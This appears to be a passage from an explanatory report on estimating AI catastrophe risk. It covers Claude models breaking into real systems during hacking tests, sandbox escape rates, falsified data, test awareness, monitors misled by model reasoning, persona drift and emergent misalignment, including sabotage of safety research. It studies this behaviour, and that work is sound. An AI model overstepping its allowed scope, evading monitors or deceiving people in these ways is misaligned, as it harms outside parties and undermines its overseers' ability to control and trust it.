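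Critics point out that the largest improvements came in tests that resembled a recent incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then built a test with a similar temptation, in which a very hard hacking exercise has an easier but forbidden route to an answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. In simulated office work, with the instructions that users get by default, the share of harmful outcomes fell only from 8.0% to 3.0%. The critics suspect that OpenAI trained away particular failures without removing the tendency that caused them.

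OpenAI says it built no training exercises to target the forbidden-route test and wrote some of its other tests after training finished. The contrast between the two settings is also weaker than it looks, because harmful outcomes in office work fell from 18.8% to 3.4% without the default instructions.

A better objection is that the monitor may have missed a larger share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's, because it judged each task by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, and better at controlling what it writes. The two models would have the same true rate if the share of severe actions the monitor caught was 47% as large for Astra as for Sol. A difference that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding, since most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade,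 but a smaller difference would still make the true gap between the models narrower than the reported one.

Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. It voiced this suspicion in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the remaining difference, but suspicion that didn't appear in the reasoning still could.

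Outside testers found much higher rates by choosing harder situations. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, a thirtyfold drop.

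Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo said Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra voiced awareness of a test in up to half of the samples.

Together, these results make it likely that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in everyday coding. Astra's behaviour is much more uncertain in the rare, high-stakes situations where a catastrophic defection would happen.

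### Four break-ins during tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by Claude models, and further searching in August turned up a fourth.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released versions.

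| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke its own practice target, couldn't abort the task, and entered an outside party's machine | Used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied user data | Lost access to the company's system, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
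| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Session timed out |

Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The harm was real but far below the threshold for a bounded disaster. The package repository removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them.

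The setup error supplied one of the factors in p, the opportunity. The models then attempted the break-ins and succeeded, often because the outside systems had weak passwords or none. The incidents stayed small because the last factor, the chance of irreversible harm, was low.

### Why one behaviour has several rates

Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, and ran its models on it. The search and the simulation give very different rates for roughly the same behaviour.

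| Episodes counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in the widest search | 7 in 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 in 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Test runs in the July search that could have reached the internet | 6 in 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
| Simulated replication with Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 runs | 4 in 5 |

The first rate, about 1.5 in 100 million, is roughly 56 million times lower than the last. Both are correct, but they cover different kinds of episodes. Most of the 481 million transcripts behind the first rate came from training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking and similar work, where the model had no outside system to attack and often no reason to attack anything. Rows further down the table include fewer of these harmless episodes to dilute the rate. In the last row, every run combined an impossible task,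 an apparently open network and an instruction to break into something.

The overall rate is the conditional rate multiplied by the chance that the situation arises. If all the models involved had behaved as Mythos 5 did in the simulation, seven harmful runs would mean that the situation arose about nine times in 481 million transcripts. This estimate is rough, because Mythos 5 was responsible for only one of the seven real runs. The simulation also used an automated auditor that tried to bring out bad behaviour, and it counted some milder acts, such as faking an identity, as severe.

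The overall rate is the right one for predicting the number of break-ins if next year's mix of work is the same as this year's, but it fails badly when the mix changes. Suppose a faulty software update leaves 10,000 agents with tasks they can't complete and a network they shouldn't be able to reach. The expected number of harmful runs is 0.00015 at the overall rate, but more than 3,000 if the conditional rate is one in three.

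Situations of this kind recur. Four of the seven real runs were repeats of a single exercise, and in all four Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its target. The coincidence of names that caused the first attack was still present in the later runs.

Password guessing is a more ordinary example of the same pattern. In Anthropic's monitoring, Fable 5.1 got round restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000. But when Anthropic set a computer task behind a login page and provided no password, every Claude model it had released tried to find or guess credentials in 100% of runs. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of getting past the login page. Customers who relied on the overall rate would have had no reason to expect this behaviour. Anthropic traced the habit to training exercises in which login pages had appeared by mistake and guessing had worked.

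The previous section's example allowed at most one attempt at catastrophe in 10,000 opportunities. The rates in these simulations are thousands of times higher, but for lesser harms. A model that will publish a malicious package to win a game may still refuse something far worse, and these experiments don't measure how quickly the rate falls as the harm grows.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The prompts had told the models that everything was simulated, and the models' written reasoning mostly repeated this. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company.

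By September Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It also said that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

The change is based largely on experiments with the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received from outside systems, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the incident. The model could recognise a real system but mostly didn't do so during the task.

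Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

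Timing also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in bounds made the model stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. So even the conditional rate is not fixed for a given model, and can more than double or halve with small changes in what the model has just read.

The encouraging case from July also looked worse after Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the point where it had backed off. The model backed off again in only about 5.5% of replays and continued the attack in most of them. In July, Anthropic had only the original run to judge from, and that run happened to go well.

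These findings increase the number of defections in the record, although no new incidents occurred. According to the July account, most of the seven runs were honest mistakes, which the definition of defection excludes. According to the September account, at least the Mythos 5 run meets that definition. The Opus 4.7 runs are harder to classify, because the model recognised that its target was real but usually said it had permission, and attacks on the target nearly stopped when Anthropic added a notice refusing access.

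Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide its actions, but it became less confident overall. On 24 July, the day it identified the first three incidents, Anthropic published a system card for Opus 5 that put the alignment risk at "very low". In its 1 September card for Mythos 5.1, it put the risk at "low".

### What the tests had missed

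Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its automated tests also rarely ran as long as the real incidents, which lasted thousands of turns.

Anthropic had run into the same problem months earlier. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, it held the model back for 24 hours of alignment testing. The worst behaviour it saw from early versions appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Anthropic explained that very long sessions are hard to simulate with an automated tester, that rare behaviour takes many transcripts to find, and that a small group of testers can't produce the variety of work that a whole company does.

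Sometimes the tests detected a difference but made it look unimportant. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found this version more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

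Monitoring after the fact would not have filled the gap. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The rates reported for Fable 5.1 come from the same monitoring system, so they may also leave out cases in which a model wrongly concluded that nothing was wrong and its reasoning misled the monitor. However, Anthropic says that its new monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably catch this behaviour, and that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

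Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, but they compare less favourably with older models. The second column below comes from separate simulated coding tasks, unrelated to hacking, that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
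|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have fallen steeply. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehave far less than Mythos 5 but no less than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two of the models involved in the real break-ins. Anthropic warns against reading much into the models' exact order, since the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

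The newer models took severe actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in these tests they were right. A model that does harm only in simulations would be safe if it could always tell them from real systems. But Mythos 5 had also stated that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for its own investigation of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR appears not to have published findings by early December 2026. It has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the risk report alone, and Anthropic could veto its publication but made no redactions. *Review of the "Risks from automated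 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more non-public data. In it, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a clean record shows

No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophic defection, although people now run roughly a trillion episodes a year. By the rule of three, a trillion clean episodes would put p below about three in a trillion. That bound is 300 times higher than the limit for one bounded disaster per century at the same level of use. It also applies to future use only if past episodes were as dangerous as future ones will be.

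Earlier models almost certainly lacked the means to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Models may still be unable to cause a catastrophe in other ways. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. The relevant record for models with Astra's abilities covers months of use rather than years.

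A clean record from weak models is almost no evidence of how often they attempt harm. Suppose a trillion episodes contained 100,000 attempts at catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. The expected number of catastrophes would be 0.0001, with a 99.99% chance of none at all. If a later model made the same number of attempts with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the expected number would be 100, and the only warning would have come from looking for the earlier failed attempts.

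Extinction raises a further difficulty, because survivors always look back on a history without it, whether the danger was large or small. Some people conclude that our survival so far is no evidence of safety.

That conclusion is too strong. Imagine 100 worlds in which AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction by now, and 100 in which it had a 90% chance. About 99 worlds in the first group and 10 in the second survive. Every survivor sees a clean record, but 91% of the surviving worlds are in the safer group, so survivors who infer from their record that they are in that group are usually right. One can avoid this result only by treating the existence of at least one surviving world as the only relevant fact, which ignores that survival was much less likely in the dangerous group.

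The dispute makes little practical difference here. If AI systems have lacked the means to cause extinction, the chance of extinction by now was small even on a pessimistic view. Suppose someone initially thought a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance were equally likely to be correct. Survival would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to only 50.2%.

Bounded disasters and near misses are better evidence because people survive to count them, but someone still has to notice them. When Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins, it had reached two of the three organisations affected, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic didn't find the earliest of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026, until August.

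## How a language model's persona drifts or changes

A persona is the character a language model acts out, by default a helpful assistant. Developers measure most misbehaviour rates while a model is playing that assistant, and those rates are a poor guide to episodes in which it plays a different character. The chance of catastrophic defection in each episode, p, therefore depends partly on how often the character changes and on what the new character does.

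### Why a model has a persona

Developers first train a language model to predict how texts continue. Those texts contain the words of millions of people and fictional characters, and predicting those words well requires some model of how each person or character thinks and writes. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports that the base version of Llama 3.1, which had been through only this first stage, correctly named the journalist who wrote a new article when given 143 words of it.

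A base model has no default character. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals, as a quiz would. Researchers found that they could get an answer by writing the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, because the most likely continuation was then the assistant's reply. Developers now strengthen this effect with post-training, a second stage of training that rewards helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model then plays the assistant nearly all the time, but it can still play other characters.

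*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the model could already play. Some of its evidence is behaviour that no developer would have trained for. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, which mentioned hiding a secret goal. The model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a stock motive for dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments.

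The early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, showed how weakly post-training can keep a model in character. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. It told him it wanted to hack other computers and urged him to leave his wife. A year later, users found that one message could make Microsoft's chatbot call itself SupremacyAGI, demand worship and threaten them with torture. Microsoft fixed this within days.

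According to Understanding AI, one out-of-character reply makes the next more likely because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. In July 2025, the version of xAI's Grok that posts on X at first praised Hitler in some replies and condemned him in others. Within 16 hours it was calling itself MechaHitler. It could read other users' posts about its remarks, which may have reinforced the change. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website had no feed of such posts and didn't change. But the feed can't be the whole explanation, because xAI had also instructed the bot on X not to worry about offending people.

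### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona inside three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer of these models turns text into thousands of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in space. Some directions in that space correspond to traits.

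The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies for each. They discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations of the rest. They did the same for the model's normal behaviour, then subtracted:

v = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the roles

The direction v is the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position is how far its activations lie along it. Roles such as consultant and analyst are close to the assistant's end, while ghost and hermit are far from it. A standard statistical method for finding the direction in which the roles differ most gave a similar axis in all three models. The axis also exists in base models. When the researchers pushed a base model's activations towards the assistant's end, it more often completed "My job is to" with supportive work, such as a therapist's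 or consultant's.

Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis by having other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant's end when they helped with coding and writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. In one of these, Qwen encouraged a user's delusion that they had found a new kind of mind, even after the user said that relatives were worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

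The researchers then tested whether a model's position predicts harmful replies. They used 2,750 opening exchanges to put the models in various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between a model's distance from the assistant and its share of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful replies. The share also depends heavily on which character has replaced the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

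Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place with a method they call activation capping. If a reply's position falls below a threshold τ, the method moves it back:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis. If τ is 10 and the position falls to 7, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the position is 12, the formula doesn't change the activation.

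The researchers tested capping against prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Without capping, these prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, which would leave the prompts working roughly a quarter to a third of the time, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these same tests, which probably makes capping look slightly better than it is. The reduction is good for a measure that has so little effect on the model's abilities, but it lowers the failure rate by a factor of only about 2.5, while the gap between test evidence and the tolerable rates for p is a factor of thousands or more.

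The default persona may also be weaker in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the direction that represents the assistant persona in other languages with the English one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little, where the direction was also only about half as strong. The paper measured activations rather than behaviour, but its results are a reason not to rely on safety tests in English alone.

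### Drift in long coding sessions

Coding agents often work for thousands of steps, far longer than the conversations in Lu's study. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured drift in real sessions that programmers had donated. They copied a session at 12 points, asked each copy unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copies so the questions couldn't affect the original session.

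Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the assistant). The researchers compared these scores with the scores after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift = score after filler − score after the real session

The main comparison covered 23 models from 10 organisations, using one session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen of the models drifted by at least 0.3 points. Among the models measured at all 12 measurement points, Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted most, by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted which models would drift.

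In a larger study of 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Coding tools regularly compact long sessions by replacing the earlier text with a summary, but this had little effect on drift. The average change across 169 compactions was only −0.03 points. A short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant brought scores close to the maximum for nearly all models. It raised scores even in models that had barely drifted, so it seems to reset the persona generally rather than correct drift specifically.

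These results concern tone more than safety. A model can lose points by answering "Python" instead of saying that it has no preferences. The measured drift also depends on which model does the scoring. Across the 57 sessions, the main scoring model found an average drift of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but results from other scoring models differed even in the direction of the drift. In the 23-model comparison, every model continued a session that a Claude model had written, so models from other companies may have been copying Claude's style.

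Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 barely drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. Yet Opus 5 tried to leave its sandbox less often than most older Claude models in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, so a large change in tone is not a reliable sign that a model will break rules.

### When narrow training changes the whole persona

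Drift happens within an episode, but further training can change the default persona itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for a wish, it answered with a wish to destroy the world, and it named leading Nazis as its ideal dinner guests. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

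How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The model did not become misaligned when it was trained on secure code, or on examples where the user asked for insecure code for teaching.

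Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of character would write such code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds before training are 1,000,000 to 1,000 to 1 for a helpful assistant, a generally malicious one, and one that is malicious only about code, and that either malicious assistant is ten times as likely as the helpful one to produce each insecure example. After six examples, the odds are 1 million to 1 billion to 1 million, so the probability that the assistant is generally malicious is 99.8%. The assistant that is malicious only about code fits the examples equally well, but it was a thousand times less likely than the generally malicious one before training. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples don't change the odds.

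Training doesn't work exactly like this, and Marks and colleagues think treating it purely as evidence about a character goes too far. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's activations before and after the harmful training and found several features linked to misaligned characters. The one that most strongly controlled the misalignment, which they call the toxic persona, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so.

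A later OpenAI study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that harmful training also weakens other features, and that restoring some of them realigns the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterward. Both results fit the idea that training brings out characters that already exist in the model.

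The training examples don't even have to look harmful. Owain Evans, who supervised the original work, described another experiment in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a model on 90 facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer. Each fact was harmless on its own, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed them all. Together they matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views.

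Later replications found the effect less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs and three in just one. The two models that became misaligned both times each had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the results are sensitive to minor features of the training data. Reply length mostly explained why a few good examples had seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once.

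Researchers also still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that competing explanations have been tested on different models and data, so the results are hard to compare. It also cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice mostly recommend harmful things. A single evil persona would not easily explain that difference.

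Several remedies reduce emergent misalignment without reliably removing it.

| Remedy | Reported result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the narrow training early | Avoided misalignment in 5 of 7 cases while keeping at least 90% of the new skill | The other two cases kept only 75% and 87% |
| Training on a few hundred good examples | Restored GPT-4o's alignment | Similar training can leave misalignment that only certain topics bring out |
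| Asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts | Cut misalignment from about 20% to 3% in one model | Targeted prompts can bring it back |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2% | At least half of the misaligned answers remained |

Wang and colleagues reported the second result. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported the last result, from tests on a Llama model trained on risky financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping themselves and summarised the work on training prompts.

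The remaining misalignment can be hard to find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and asking for the bad behaviour in the prompt. All three could produce models that passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. Evans gives the example of a model trained on recipes for poisonous seafood mixed with normal recipes for other food. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when asked about the maritime industry.

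Better examples in pretraining don't seem to solve the problem either. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the final assistant better behaved. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that narrow harmful training still misaligned every version of the model in that work, including the one that started out best behaved.

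### The Waluigi argument

Soon after the Sydney episode, Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) argued that a switch to a hostile persona is likely and hard to reverse. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games, and Nardo claims that training a model to be a Luigi makes a Waluigi easier to bring out.

Nardo gives three reasons. Texts that state a rule often go on to describe someone breaking it. Once a character has been specified in detail, which takes a lot of information, specifying its opposite takes very little more. Stories also tend to give a hero an opponent with opposite traits.

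The claimed reason the switch is hard to reverse is that a hostile character can pretend to be polite, but a truly polite one would never make threats. A polite reply therefore fits both characters, while a single threat rules out the polite one. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation would end with the hostile character in place, and cited Sydney, which turned rude in published conversations but did not turn polite again.

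Commenters objected that polite replies are evidence too. Suppose Luigi is always polite, Waluigi is polite half the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of Luigi. The chance of ever seeing a rude reply stays below 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

Others replied that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it can use only the last ten replies, the probability of Waluigi can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so there is always some risk of a switch. If Waluigi also stays rude after the first rude reply, a permanent switch is certain in the long run. How long that takes depends heavily on how much text the model can use.

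| Replies the model can see | Chance that the next one is rude, if all of these were polite |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2,050 |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 40 | 1 in 2.2 trillion |

Nardo accepted that the mathematical objection might be right, and later added that a switch is not inevitable because a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

The drift measurements mostly count against the argument. In Lu's conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. This suggests that models mostly respond to the current message and don't get stuck in an earlier position. In one test, a prompt turned Qwen into a broker of illegal trading tips. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's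 range and refused a request about fake passports in half of the replays.

Compaction is a rough test of the memory argument because it discards much of the evidence that the model has been behaving well. If the argument applied to coding agents, compaction should increase drift, but Ding and colleagues found almost no change. They measured tone rather than hostility, so their result doesn't rule out a rare switch to hostility.

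Drift doesn't usually turn the assistant into its opposite, either. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the assistant persona, the models often became mystical and theatrical. A reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes an Anthropic report about models that entered a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns in about 13% of some test conversations. Anthropic had seen no comparable states. Models do seem to tend toward certain states, but the best-documented one is harmless.

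Nardo also proposed a version of the argument in which the hostile character behaves perfectly until a particular phrase triggers it, so polite replies are no evidence that the character is absent. The model that misbehaved only when the sea was mentioned is similar, though its misalignment came from harmful training data rather than from training it to be good.

### What a change of persona does to p

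If a model can play several characters, its overall rate is an average over them:

p = Σ P(persona) × P(catastrophic defection, given that persona)

Suppose, using invented numbers, the assistant causes a catastrophe once in a trillion episodes. In one episode in 10,000, the model becomes a different character that causes one once in a million episodes. The second character adds a risk of one in 10 billion per episode, which makes p about a hundred times higher than the assistant's own rate. A developer therefore can't estimate p from the default character alone. For the second character to add no more than one in a trillion, the model would have to switch to it in at most one episode in a million.

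Nobody has measured the second rate, and the drift studies are weak evidence about it. Most of the harmful replies that Lu and colleagues counted answered harmful requests, so they are cases of misuse rather than defection. The conversations with vulnerable users are closer to defection, because the model worked against the person it was supposed to help. But the harm in those conversations came from what the model said, whereas a catastrophe would usually require a long series of competent actions. A persona that rambles about mystical truths is probably worse at carrying out such actions than the assistant persona is.

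Emergent misalignment is more worrying because the model can keep its skills. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Evans sees no sign that stronger models are immune, and expects them to be better at deception when they become misaligned. A single update that caused this kind of change would also affect every copy of the model.

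A stable persona would not remove the risk either. In the 2026 break-ins, the models were still acting as diligent assistants trying to finish a task.

### Personas in more capable models

If a persona governs nearly everything a model does, developers can make the model safe by giving it a good character and keeping that character stable. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to have this much influence. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has. Second, when training rewards goal-directed behaviour, adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new kind of agent.

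Views differ on what lies behind the persona. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien monster from horror fiction, which has goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. On a view in between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to show and so pursue an aim that none of the personas has.

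The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In one experiment, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave both about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's text as well as the assistant's, which counts against the strictest form of the operating-system view. This could mean that the underlying model has preferences, or only that the assistant's traits also affect other text.

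Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could weaken the role of personas. They noticed no such weakening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only an impression. Evans also thinks that most sophisticated behaviour comes from personas, except possibly in models that cheat to earn rewards in training, which may have a motive that isn't fully part of the assistant's character.

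In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, J Bostock accepts the persona theory for the sake of argument but still expects it to fail for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Pretraining text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate from human characters. Developers would make the model superintelligent by rewarding it for solving enormous numbers of programming and mathematics problems, which is very different from how people grow up and reflect on their values. Bostock argues that this different process will produce different values, and that even small differences could be disastrous in a system that powerful.

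One critic in the comments points out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the argument may rule out almost every route. Another expects a model's motives to persist as it becomes more capable, and thinks the danger is a persona that was resentful all along and stops hiding it once it has enough power. A third replies that developers don't need to align a superintelligence directly. They could build AI safety researchers of roughly human ability, whose characters are well represented in the training text, and let them work on that problem.

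The third reply matters most for deciding whether to run a present-day system while people work on a safer successor. Bostock's objection still applies to the later systems, but the reply makes it much weaker for models that are still close to human ability. The reply also depends on the AI researchers keeping their good character through long, unusual work, which no drift study has tested.

A different criticism applies to present models as well. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online material for a book that warns against superintelligence, treats the link between different kinds of good behaviour as mildly good news. But it argues that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, and that the important thing is the machinery that determines which persona the model shows. Prompts and narrow training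 easily change a model's character, which supports this concern but doesn't show that the machinery has goals.

Marks and colleagues describe how a model that switches between characters could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so a monitor that looked for signs of a lying character would find nothing.

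## When failures are not independent

The formula for getting through N episodes without a catastrophe, (1 − p)^N, assumes that the episodes are independent and that p, the chance of catastrophe in each one, is known. For a language model, nobody knows p, and the episodes are not independent because all copies of the model share the same trained network and often the same instructions and safeguards. The real odds can be better than the formula implies or far worse, depending on what the copies share.

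### One unknown rate for every copy

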